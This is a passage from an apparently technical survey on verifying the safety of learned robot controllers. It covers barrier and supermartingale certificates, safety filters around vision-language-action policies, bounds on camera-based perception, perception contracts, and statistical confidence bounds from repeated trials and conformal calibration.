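The values of V along a run then form a supermartingale, and the probability that the run ever reaches an unsafe state is at most V(x_0). We can prove this by stopping each run when V first reaches 1. The average of V at the end still can't exceed V(x_0). Each stopped run contributes at least 1 to that average and no run contributes less than zero, so the fraction of runs that are stopped is at most V(x_0). If V starts at 0.001, the probability of a collision is at most 0.1%, however long the run lasts. If an attacker is present, the inequality has to hold for every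 perturbation the attacker may choose at each step.

Some robots have no such function. If every step carries a one-in-a-million chance of a gust that no controller can withstand, the drone will eventually crash. The engineer can then allow V to rise by c per step on average, which limits the probability of a crash within T steps to V(x_0) + cT. With V(x_0) = 0.001, c = 0.000001 and ten steps per second, the limit is 3.7% for one hour of flight.

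It is easy to make mistakes about guarantees that extend beyond a fixed time limit. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan titled *Almost-sure safety guarantees of stochastic zero-control barrier functions do not hold*.

Researchers also train neural networks as supermartingales and verify them afterwards. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites one such learner-verifier framework, by Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues. Verification is harder here than for systems without noise, because the verifier must bound an average over the noise in every state. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checking these certificates while the system runs.

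### A proof for a car, and two networks that failed it

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, extended the braking argument to a car that follows another on a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step. They used it to prove a rule for which accelerations the car may choose, without fixing a particular controller. The core of the rule is that if both cars brake to a standstill, they must still be at least one car length L apart:

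x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B).

Here x_e and v_e are the position and speed of the controlled car, and x_o and v_o are those of the car ahead. The proof assumes the weakest braking b for the controlled car and the strongest braking B for the car ahead. If both drive at 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 34 m plus a car length. To keep its speed or accelerate, the controlled car also needs the same allowance for reaction time as in the wall example.

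The proof rules out collisions for a drive of any length, provided the car starts with enough distance to stop. It holds for all values of the constants, and the reaction time and braking force may vary during the drive within their bounds. The car ahead may accelerate or brake at any moment within its physical limits.

Prebet and colleagues then tested whether trained networks obey the rule. Each network chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. Their verifier searched the invariant set for states in which the network picks a forbidden action. They started a simulation from one state in each region the verifier found.

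| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a forbidden action | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them all | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Simulated crashes, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The second network had trained with cars that often braked suddenly, and it had no crashes in 1,000 randomly sampled test runs. The verifier still found thousands of states from which the network crashed.

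In 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of its crashes with hard braking, the simulated car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, the braking car stopped in time.

The simulator's commands caused a larger mismatch. Its original "brake" command only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s responds by accelerating to 15 m/s. The proof doesn't apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues trained their networks with direct commands instead.

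Neither network passed, but the first could drive safely under supervision. On its own, it crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard. Prebet and colleagues then added a program that checked each action the network chose against the proved rule. One version replaced forbidden actions with braking, and another picked the permitted action that the network rated highest. The car never crashed with either version, and the mean reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5.

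### A filter around an unverified policy

Engineers call such a program a safety filter. The policy proposes an action, and the filter checks whether every state that could follow lies in S. If so, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes a fallback action that is known to keep it in S.

The proof doesn't use any property of the policy, so the policy can be a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters. The proof also holds if an attacker controls every pixel of the policy's input, so it covers a sticker of any size. But the owner has to trust three other things.

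The filter for the wall needs a state estimate that always gives the distance to the wall to within 0.5 m. If that estimate comes from the camera that the attacker controls, the attack can mislead both the policy and the filter.

The model of the dynamics also has to be correct, as in the wet road example. For a robot arm, the model has to include the weight of the cup and the delay between a command and the movement.

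Finally, a safe action has to exist in every state of S. A car in front of a wall can always brake, but several safety rules can conflict. Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s and the coffee spills if it slows by more than 2 m/s². The arm then needs 25 cm to stop without spilling. If the engineer designed S around a braking rate of 5 m/s², S includes states where the arm is moving at full speed only 10 cm from the box. At full speed and 15 cm away, every action either spills the coffee or hits the box.

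A verifier can check in advance that a safe action always exists. Li, Zhong and colleagues do this for continuous-time systems in which the action affects the motion linearly. In these systems, the action that does most to keep the system safe is at a corner of the permitted range, so the verifier only has to check the corners at each state.

### Verifying a small final module

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a system that splits the policy into two parts and verifies only one of them. A large foundation model processes the camera image and the instruction and passes on a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines these numbers with readings from safety sensors, such as a laser scanner, and selects the action. The verifier checks the small network for every list of numbers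 that the large model could produce. A hallucination or a manipulated image can therefore change where the robot tries to go, but it can't invalidate the certificate.

The safety rules forbid certain actions for certain sensor readings. For example, the indoor robot must not drive forward if the scanner detects an obstacle within 20 cm straight ahead. The verifier divides the small network's input space into a region where the network is certified to obey the rules and an uncertified region. During a run, a filter checks the action only if the current input is in the uncertified region.

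| Simulated task | Share of inputs certified | Success without filter | Success with filter | Runs with a violation, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

With the filter, there were no violations in any of the four tasks. Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor policy on a real wheeled robot for 18 episodes. With the filter, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes and never collided. Without it, the success rate was the same, but the robot collided in 27.8% of episodes.

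The certificate is statistical. In the simulated tasks, it gives 99.99% confidence that the robot breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified region, by volume. Because a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often, Corsi and colleagues multiply the 0.5% by the highest density of visits. If the indoor robot with the custom model visits some inputs 100 times as often as it would under an even spread, their bound allows violations in up to 39% of steps. The filter doesn't prevent these violations, because it is switched off in the certified region. With three possible moves and five rules, a program could check every action, but Corsi and colleagues developed the method for harder cases, where actions are continuous and finding a safe replacement takes too long.

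Obeying the rules also doesn't prove that the robot never collides, because nobody has shown that the rules keep it in an invariant set. The simulated robot drives at most 6 cm per quarter-second step, so it can probably stop before a wall, but a person walking at 1 m/s covers 25 cm in that time. If obstacles closer than 20 cm fill both the left and right ends of the scan, the rules forbid all three of the robot's moves. The outdoor robot avoids this problem because its rules never forbid turning.

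The scanner readings need as much scrutiny as the network. The policy uses 11 rays spaced 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 6 cm at 20 cm from the scanner. On the real robot, a ray that returns no valid reading counts as 3 m of free space. Both the small network and the filter could therefore register a glass door that reflects the laser away as an open path.

### Dead ends

An action can satisfy every local safety rule and still leave the policy with no safe way to finish its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a safe dead end. Its method, feasible-future decoding, leaves a vision-language-action model unchanged but sometimes replaces the model's chosen action with another from its list of likely actions.

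In its simplest form, the ideal score for an action is

(probability that the policy picks it) × (probability that the policy then completes the task safely).

Suppose the policy picks "forward" with probability 0.7 and "turn" with probability 0.3, and completes the task safely in 10% of cases after "forward" and 60% after "turn". Multiplying each action's probability by its rate of safe completion gives scores of 0.07 for "forward" and 0.18 for "turn", so the robot should turn. An action that leads to a dead end always scores zero because the task can't be completed safely after it.

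Nguyen and colleagues can't compute the second probability during a run, because that would require simulating many futures for each action. They replace it with a score based on recent failures, the distance to the target and similar information. The robot reconsiders its action only after a warning sign, for example when the policy is about to repeat a move that has just failed.

In six simulated settings, this lowered the mean safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. A method that considered only local safety lowered the cost by 36% to 88%, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. Some of that cost reduction came from episodes that ended early.

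The contribution of the score for future safety is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues compared a small weight on that score with a weight of zero, and the small weight lowered the mean cost in only four of the six settings. In one of the others, it raised the cost and lowered success by three points. Much of the benefit probably comes from not repeating failed moves. In a separate test with real simulated futures, safe completions rose from 48 to 52 out of 172 episodes. The researchers state that their score does not certify that a safe completion is still possible.

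### A learned safety estimate without a proof

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses an estimate of the safe set to train a vision-language-action model. A separate network, the critic, takes an image and an action and estimates the worst safety margin that will follow. This is a learned version of the value function in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Training improves only task performance where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, and only safety elsewhere. Another vision-language model supplies the safety margins by scoring each image for hazards such as a nearby obstacle. The trained policy runs without a filter.

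On five simulated tasks, Tayal and Nambi report 57% less safety cost on average than SafeVLA, an earlier training method that penalises unsafe behaviour everywhere, though averaging their per-task reductions gives 47%. The share of runs that reached the goal without any violation rose by 13 percentage points on average. For a robot arm that had to reach past an obstacle, safety cost fell from 13.4 to 3.5 and the share of safe, successful runs rose from 34% to 45%.

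These are large improvements, but they don't establish a safe set. The critic learns from a finite number of runs and from another model's scores, so it can rate a dangerous state as safe, and Tayal and Nambi report only measured safety. Even an exact solution of their training equation would not prove a state safe, because the equation discounts the future by a factor γ at each step. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash k steps ahead, and −1 from then on. The equation gives the current state a value of 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for any crash at least 69 steps away, so the critic would rate the state as safe.

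### Safe, but not necessarily successful

An agent can satisfy the barrier condition forever without completing its task, as a parked car does. A filter guarantees that a robot arm won't hit a box, but the arm may stop in front of the box and never deliver its cup. In FEARL's indoor task, the filter removed every violation by the vision-language-action model but also lowered the model's success rate by 12 points.

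A Lyapunov function could prove that the arm reaches a given position, but its condition must hold for the whole closed loop, including the policy. An engineer could instead let a small verified controller take over whenever the large policy stops making progress. This would guarantee that the arm reaches the given position, but not that it is the right position for the instruction.

Even the guarantee against hitting the box requires a distance measurement with a known maximum error. FEARL's robot measures this distance with a laser scanner, but the arm with the cup has only its camera. The engineer therefore has to prove how far an altered image can shift the estimated position of the box.

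## What can be proved when the robot sees through a camera?

Most tools that enclose reachable states work on policies that receive a few numbers, such as a position and a speed, but the arm with the cup receives an image. To bound its next action, an engineer has to bound the images that the camera P can produce over a range of states, and then the actions that the policy can choose from those images. Nobody has an equation for P, because the image depends on the lens, the lamp, the glaze on the cup and whatever else is in view. Even with an equation, a small range of states can produce a wide range of images, which loosens the bounds on the action.

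A camera with a single row of five pixels shows how this happens. A dark pole, exactly one pixel wide, stands in front of a white wall. Let d_j be the darkness of pixel j, from 0 for white to 1 for black. If the pole stands halfway between pixels 1 and 2, each of them is half dark. The policy computes the pole's position as

d_1 + 2d_2 + 3d_3 + 4d_4 + 5d_5,

which is exact for every real image. If the pole may stand anywhere from pixel 1 to pixel 5, every d_j can take any value between 0 and 1. An algorithm that stores only these five ranges has to allow for an image with no pole and an image with five, so the computed position could be anything from 0 to 15.

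Linear bounds solve the problem over a small range. For a pole at 1 + t, with t between 0 and 1, the algorithm can record that d_1 = 1 − t and d_2 = t. The computed position is then 1 + t, which gives the true range [1, 2], while separate ranges for the two pixels would give [0, 3]. Over the full range, however, the darkness of pixel 3 rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so linear bounds on it are loose, and the engineer has to divide the states into small pieces.

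### Pixel limits and physical changes

A limit on how much each pixel can change describes sensor noise well but object movement poorly. Moving the pole by one pixel turns one white pixel black and one black pixel white. To cover this, the limit must let every pixel take any value, which allows every possible image. Dimming the lamp by 10% darkens a white pixel by about 25 levels out of 255, roughly three times the 8-level limit at which even networks trained for verification have low certified accuracy. A slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*).

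In each of these cases, one physical quantity (a position, a brightness or an angle) changes many pixels together. If the engineer has a model of how the image depends on that quantity, a certificate can bound the quantity instead of the pixels.

### Drawing the scene object by object

Some early models of this kind came from work on aircraft landing, where a few simple shapes describe the scene. According to Estornell and colleagues, the tool NNLander-VeriF derives exact limits on the image from a range of camera positions, but only for one combination of rotation and shift.

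Their own method, from July 2025, treats the picture as a stack of objects that move separately. Each object has a mask α, which marks its pixels, and a formula that turns the state into a rotation and a shift. In Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links, the first link rotates about a fixed joint. The second link rotates by its own angle and then shifts to wherever the first one ends. With a background Y_0 and one object Y_1, each pixel is

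(1 − α_1) Y_0 + α_1 Y_1,

and each further object covers those behind it in the same way. An older program, DeepG, bounds every object's pixels and mask by linear functions of its rotation and shift. Bound propagation then combines the objects and continues through the policy and the physics, which gives a box around the next state.

Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets for Acrobot, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with policies that receive colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. The sets remained informative for several steps. At the largest image size, bounding the images for one step took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The gap between the computed sets and sampled runs grew with every step, fastest for Acrobot with the largest images. Each image size had its own policy, so either the extra pixels or a more erratic policy could explain the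 faster growth.

These bounds cover the worst case, but only for a simulated camera that produces images as the model assumes. The arm's overhead camera fits this model fairly well, since a cup sliding across a table mainly shifts and rotates in the image. Shadows, reflections in the cup's glaze and a forearm rising towards the lens change the image in ways that are harder to describe with simple formulas.

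### Moving the camera or the object

For more realistic scenes, an engineer can build a three-dimensional model from photographs. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many coloured, translucent blobs. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, uses a network that gives the colour and density at each point. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on all the images such a model can produce over a range of camera positions and angles.

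Standard tools could bound most of the calculations, but not the sorting of blobs by distance, which determines which blobs hide others. If the order of two blobs is uncertain, bounding each place in the sorted list separately allows combinations that no order produces. Ji and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs. If a blob with opacity a_j is nearer to the camera than another, it multiplies the other's contribution to the image by 1 − a_j. Otherwise it leaves that contribution unchanged. This gives the same image as sorting when the inputs are fixed, and tighter bounds when they are uncertain.

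In one test, a camera circled an object, and a standard classifier had to recognise the object from every angle. Ji and colleagues divided the circle into 62,832 intervals. For the airplane, each interval corresponds to about 4 mm of camera movement at a distance of 40 m.

| Object (Gaussian-splat scene) | Intervals with correct labels in sampled images | Intervals certified | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
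| Airplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |

In a second test, closer to what the arm needs, a network had to estimate an object's position with an error of at most 20%. Depending on the scene, Ji and colleagues certified this for 22% to 70% of the intervals along the camera's path, while sampling found no error above 20% in 38% to 75% of them. These results concern single images, and they list certifying control as future work. The proofs also assume that the reconstructed scene matches the real one. The blobs in this version have fixed colours, for example, so a highlight on the reconstructed cup can't shift when the camera moves, as a real one would.

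Randomized smoothing can also certify physical movements. Ji and colleagues credit Hu with the first such certificates for camera motion, which need a dense three-dimensional scan and cover only small movements. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *COMMIT*, move the object instead. Their detectors locate the car ahead from a camera image, a laser scan or both, and the car may turn by up to 30° either way. A turn that large changes the image far too much for one certificate, so they divide it into steps of 0.1°. If the image changes by at most M_x within a step and the scan by at most M_p, they apply median smoothing with

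ε/σ = √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²),

where σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels for the two sensors. The calculation assumes that the change within a step is largest between its two ends, which Huang and colleagues checked by measurement but didn't prove.

The tests covered five detectors and 62 simulated scenes. In all 62 scenes, one detector was certified to report the car with at least 80% confidence for any turn of up to 30°. Certifying the car's position was much harder. Only one detector had any scenes in which the reported box provably overlaps the true one by at least half (shared volume divided by combined volume), and it did so in 53% of them. Another detector kept that overlap in every scene under attack but had no certified scenes, so its bounds were very loose. A robot needs an obstacle's position to steer around it. The certificates also cover only one frame at a time.

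### A learned stand-in for the camera

If nobody can describe the scene with formulas, a neural network can learn to generate images of it. In 2022, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn a robot's state into a realistic image. Such a surrogate camera model replaces P in the closed loop. It and the policy together form a single network from state to action, whose outputs ordinary verification tools can bound.

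A GAN also takes random numbers, called latent variables, that make its images vary. A proof has to cover a range of these numbers too, but they have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range corresponds to the real camera. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the latent variables blur the object's outline and add noise to the background in the computed bounds. They instead use a decoder that takes only the state and always produces the same image for it.

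They train the decoder g on pairs of states and images. For a real image I and a drawn image Î = g(s), the loss is

(average over pixels of w · (Î − I)²) + λ · ‖π(Î) − π(I)‖².

The first part compares the pixels and gives a larger weight w to the ones that matter more. The first version of the study gave more weight to dark pixels, because the objects were darker than the background. The second part compares the policy's actions on the two images, since an edge drawn one pixel too far left could change the action even though a slightly wrong shade of grey on the wall may not. Comparing actions ties the decoder to one policy, so an engineer who retrains the policy should retrain the decoder too.

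The revised study covers four simulated tasks, which are balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill, swinging a pendulum and braking a vehicle. The images are 96 × 96 pixels in greyscale, and both networks are small. Geng and colleagues compared the decoder with a GAN, using the same starting boxes and verifier. With the decoder, the robustness intervals, which bound the margin by which runs satisfy or violate their property, were 1.9 to 69 times narrower, and the reachable tubes were 2.0 to 637 times smaller. The decoder also imitated the camera better, with a squared pixel error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower.

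Removing an input from the decoder makes the computed sets smaller in any case. In these simulations, the removal leaves out no possible images, because each state has exactly one. On a real table, the same arm position looks different at noon and at dusk, and a decoder without an input for lighting can produce only one of those images.

### Choosing what to split

Geng and colleagues also measured how much of the looseness comes from the images and the policy. They replaced the bound on the action with the action's range over a dense grid of states, which removes nearly all the looseness from those two sources. The images and the policy caused 36% to 62% of the excess width, depending on the task, for starting boxes 1% as wide as the full range in each variable, and 83% to 96% for boxes 10% as wide.

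The verifier therefore splits undecided boxes. Halving all four variables of the cart and pole turns one box into 16, so the choice of which variable to split matters. The study's action-guided rule uses simulated runs to find the variable that makes the policy's actions differ most. The cart's speed doesn't show in a single image and hardly affects the property directly, but it changes where the cart appears in the next images. The action-guided rule chose the speed in 34% of its splits, while a rule based on the property chose it in 6%. The table gives the share of starting states that remained undecided after 400 seconds for the first two tasks and 800 seconds for the others.

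| Variable to split | Car on a hill | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.01% | 20.44% | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| The widest | 1.01% | 12.64% | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| Chosen by the property | 1.01% | 4.29% | 63.36% | 60.96% |
| Chosen by the actions | 1.01% | 4.31% | 8.18% | 55.55% |

The gain is large for the cart and pole, but more than half of the braking task is still undecided. These shares are for robots whose images come from the decoder, and Geng and colleagues state that their certificates don't extend to the real system.

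### From the surrogate to the real camera

A proof about the surrogate extends to the real robot if the engineer can bound the difference between the drawn and real images. Suppose that each pixel of the drawn image is within m of the real one at every state the run may visit. An attack that changes each real pixel by at most ε then produces an image whose pixels are within m + ε of the drawn ones. So a proof that covers the surrogate against attacks of size m + ε also covers the real robot against attacks of size ε.

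In practice, m is large wherever the surrogate draws an edge in slightly the wrong place, and it is hard to establish from photographs. If one pixel corresponds to 1 mm on the table, a pixel at the cup's edge can change from black to white while the cup moves 1 mm, and so can the same pixel in the surrogate's image. The difference between the two can therefore change by up to twice the full brightness range per millimetre. To be sure that the mismatch at any cup position between two photographed positions is at most 2/255 higher than at the nearer one, the engineer needs a photograph every 0.008 mm. That means about 5,100 photographs along a 4 cm line and at least 26 million for a 4 cm square, and these cover only one position of the arm and the lamp.

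An engineer can instead bound the difference between the policy's actions on the two images and treat that difference as a disturbance. This leaves out pixel differences that don't affect the policy's actions, but the bound still has to hold at every state the run may visit, including those reached only under attack. If an attacker alters the images, the bound also has to hold for the altered images, which the decoder wasn't trained on.

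The available bounds are therefore mostly statistical. In the first version of their study, Geng and colleagues started pairs of runs from the same state, one with the original camera and one with the decoder, and recorded how far apart they drifted. From these records, they used conformal calibration to calculate a distance that a comparable new pair stays within with 95% probability. Widening the final reachable set by that distance reduced the share of successful starting cells that they could certify from 96% to 94% for the car on the hill, from 93% to 65% for the pendulum and from 85% to 13% for the cart and pole. They attribute the last drop to the cart's physics, which amplifies small deviations. In the revised version, they leave the transfer to the real system for future work.

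The guarantee for the widened sets is weaker than it seems, because the 5% of runs it leaves out don't have to be spread evenly over the starting states. The cart's starting region had 3,600 cells, so all the failures could lie in the same 180 cells, and the bound would be useless for those. The "real" camera was also simulated, and nobody attacked it during the runs.

For reconstructed scenes, *QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a bound on the colour error of each pixel, using photographs that weren't used to fit the model. With a target of 90%, the bounds held for 89.6% of test pixels in one collection of scenes and 92.1% in another, up from 69.6% and 80.1% before calibration. The guarantee is an average over pixels and views, so it allows 1,000 pixels in a 10,000-pixel image to have errors above their bounds, even if all of those pixels are on the cup.

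### Perception contracts

Many robots have a perception network that turns the image into a few numbers and a separate controller that uses them. For these robots, a perception contract keeps images out of the safety proof. The contract M lists, for each state x, the set M(x) of readings that the network may return. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give two conditions for a set R of safe states and a range of environments, such as different kinds of weather:

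1. Conformance: in every state in R and every environment in the range, the network's reading is in M(x).
2. Correctness: from every state in R, the controller's response to any reading in M(x) leads to another state in R.

Together, these conditions make R an invariant set. The car with an allowed error of 0.5 m in its distance to the wall relied on a simple contract of this kind. State-based tools can prove correctness without analyzing images. The camera makes only conformance difficult to prove, and developers usually check conformance on recorded data.

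During a run, the robot has the reading but not the state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse, to bound the state from the reading. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used learned contracts this way. If a contract allows a 5% error in the distance to a wall, a reading of 10 m means that the true distance is between 9.52 and 10.53 m. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states, 9.52 m from the wall.

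Miao and colleagues prove that this is safe if the contract holds and if every action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition makes sense for braking but is doubtful for steering. Cars 1 m left and 1 m right of the lane's centre are equally close to leaving the lane but need opposite corrections.

The method was tested in a driving simulator with three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With exact readings, the car followed another vehicle safely in all 54 combinations. With readings from two standard vision networks, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 combinations with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the set that the contract gave.

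The contract was a network trained on about 5,000 pairs of states and readings. On new data, its sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The theorem requires 100%, so the 33 corrected drives are good test results but not proofs.

A contract learned from weather data covers errors caused by conditions such as fog, but not errors caused by an attacker who alters pixels. An engineer can bound the two kinds of error separately and add the limits. Suppose that the arm estimates the position of the box by median smoothing, and that tests without an attack support an error limit of 5 mm. The smoothing proof limits how far an attack of a given length can shift this estimate. It needs no model of the scene because it starts from the camera's image. If the proof gives a limit of 20 mm, the contract's total error limit is 25 mm, and a safety filter can keep that much extra distance from the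 box.

### Objects that nobody modelled

If someone reaches across the table while the arm is moving, the geometric model has no mask for the hand, the reconstructed scene has no blobs for it, and no decoder input can produce it. A mismatch bound from recordings of an empty table also no longer applies, because the new run isn't comparable to the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties even with cluttered backgrounds and large lighting changes.

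An engineer who expects hands in the camera's view can add a hand to the model as another object with its own range of positions. This enlarges the set of possible images at every step, and the model still omits objects the engineer didn't expect, such as a cat. Certificates against patches don't require a list of objects, because they allow any content within a region of limited size.

The robot can also check its images during the run. If a second sensor measures the positions of the arm, the cup and the box, the computer can test whether the actual image lies within the set that the proof covered for those positions. If it does, the bound on the action is valid at that step, whatever else is on the table. Otherwise the arm has to switch to a fallback that is safe without the camera, such as a gentle stop. An arm with no second sensor has to rely on a mismatch bound from earlier runs, and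 the reliability of that bound depends on how many runs there were and how the engineer chose them.

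## What do repeated trials prove?

Suppose the arm carries the cup 300 times and never touches the box. An engineer can bound its failure rate from these runs alone, without a model of the camera, the policy or the table. If each run failed independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs would be (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, that is 0.049. A failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. After n clean runs, the 95% limit is

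1 − 0.05^{1/n} ≈ 3/n.

Setting an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At ten seconds each, these runs would occupy the arm for almost a year. A single failure would raise the limit.

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this calculation to any number of failures. If a robot succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 65%. The upper end is the success rate at which 3 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of experiments, whatever that rate is and however few runs there are.

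Many papers use the Wilson interval, an approximation, instead of the exact interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson interval for every possible result of ten trials, and for 3 successes it runs from 11% to 60%. It is narrower than the exact interval partly because its coverage can fall below 95%, so the exact interval is safer for a certificate. *Physical AI* (2026) gives an exact interval with a lower end of only 83.2% for 20 successes in 20 runs.

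Robotics papers often rely on samples of about this size. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), if two policies get 20 runs each and their success rates differ by 18 percentage points, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy that scored lower is the better one. Scoring partial progress helps with such comparisons. In one case the review cites, graded scores established a difference in 18 trials that would have taken 80 trials scored as success or failure.

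### What counts as a trial

The formulas require independent runs, but robot trials can share a setup, an operator or a long period of continuous operation, as *Physical AI* points out. If the engineer used the same cup in all 300 runs, the 1% limit applies only to that cup. A claim about new cups depends on the number of cups tested. With 30 randomly chosen cups, ten runs each and no failures, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of cups would cause a failure in ten runs.

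A bound also applies only to the system that produced the runs. If the engineer changes how often the arm queries its policy, the trials must start over. A simulator can supply millions of runs, but the resulting bound applies to the simulated arm. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims for tight confidence intervals on real performance when real trials are expensive and the simulator is inaccurate.

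### Conformal calibration

Some proofs need a limit on the size of an error instead of a failure rate. The safety filter around the arm, for example, needs to know how far the camera's estimate of the box position can be from the truth. Conformal calibration obtains such a limit from recorded runs in which a second instrument measured the true position:

1. Fix the policy, the network that estimates the position and the definition of the score. Don't reuse any run that helped to train them.
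2. Record K runs and give each run one score, the largest position error at any of its 100 steps.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold C is the score at rank ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the accepted probability of error and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new run, the error stays at or below C at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest score. The new run's score is equally likely to take any rank among all 100 scores, and it exceeds C only if it ranks in the top five.

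This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. The runs are not exchangeable if the lamp dims during the day and the new run comes last. The errors may follow any distribution, which *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao et al., 2024) describes as a main attraction of the method for robots with learned components. CertVLA (Lu et al.) also uses conformal calibration.

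The rank in step 3 must not exceed K, so K must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. A 95% guarantee therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

### One score for the whole run

The engineer could instead calibrate a separate threshold for each step and add up the error probabilities, as a theorem in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows. To keep the total at 5% over 100 steps, each threshold can have only a 0.05% chance of failing. This takes at least 1,999 runs instead of 19.

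Adding the probabilities also overestimates the chance of a bad run when errors occur together. A run with glare on the lens may have large errors at 40 steps, but it is only one bad run. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) identifies this union bound as a possible reason for overly cautious limits.

Neighbouring steps in a run resemble each other, so 19 runs of 100 steps don't provide 1,900 independent samples. For a two-armed robot, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths an anomaly score over time and keeps only the maximum for each run. The runs therefore have to be exchangeable, but the steps within them don't. The calibrated threshold limits how often a normal run triggers a false alarm, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector catches a failure, because the calibration uses no failed runs.

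When errors grow over time, the last steps determine the plain maximum, and the resulting threshold is too wide for the early steps. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) rescales each error before taking the maximum, so that coordinates and times with naturally large errors don't dominate. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) sets aside some of the calibration runs to optimise how the step errors are combined.

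### What the 95% refers to

The probability in step 4 is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs, so a particular threshold may do worse. With 19 runs and δ = 0.05, C is the largest score, and there is a 14% chance that it covers fewer than 90% of future runs.

An engineer who wants confidence in one particular threshold needs more data. The largest score from 59 runs covers at least 95% of future runs with 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This is the same calculation as for clean runs, with "the score exceeds C" as the failure. Lindemann and colleagues give a general formula for such guarantees, but it uses Hoeffding's inequality and needs more than 600 runs for the same claim.

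As with the surrogate camera, neither version guarantees 95% for every starting state. For example, the bound in *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) holds simultaneously at all sampled times in a run, but only on average over runs.

Using the threshold can also undermine it. If the filter makes the arm pass the box at a greater distance, the camera sees the box from new angles, and the new runs aren't exchangeable with the recorded ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) repairs this by limiting how far the policy may change between rounds. The new threshold has to be at least

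old threshold + β_T × (largest change in the policy's action),

where β_T bounds how much a change of policy can alter a trajectory of T steps. If the old threshold is 5 mm, the elbow command changes by at most 0.001 rad and β_T is 2,000 mm per radian, the new threshold is 7 mm. For a system that amplifies differences, β_T can grow exponentially with T, and the correction soon becomes useless.

A planner that compares many possible plans causes a similar problem. *JEPA-Shield* states that its guarantee doesn't hold for all the candidates at once. The guarantee applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration data. This condition is hard to meet because a planner that picks the plan with the largest predicted clearance tends to favour plans whose clearance the model overestimates.

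### Policies in new environments

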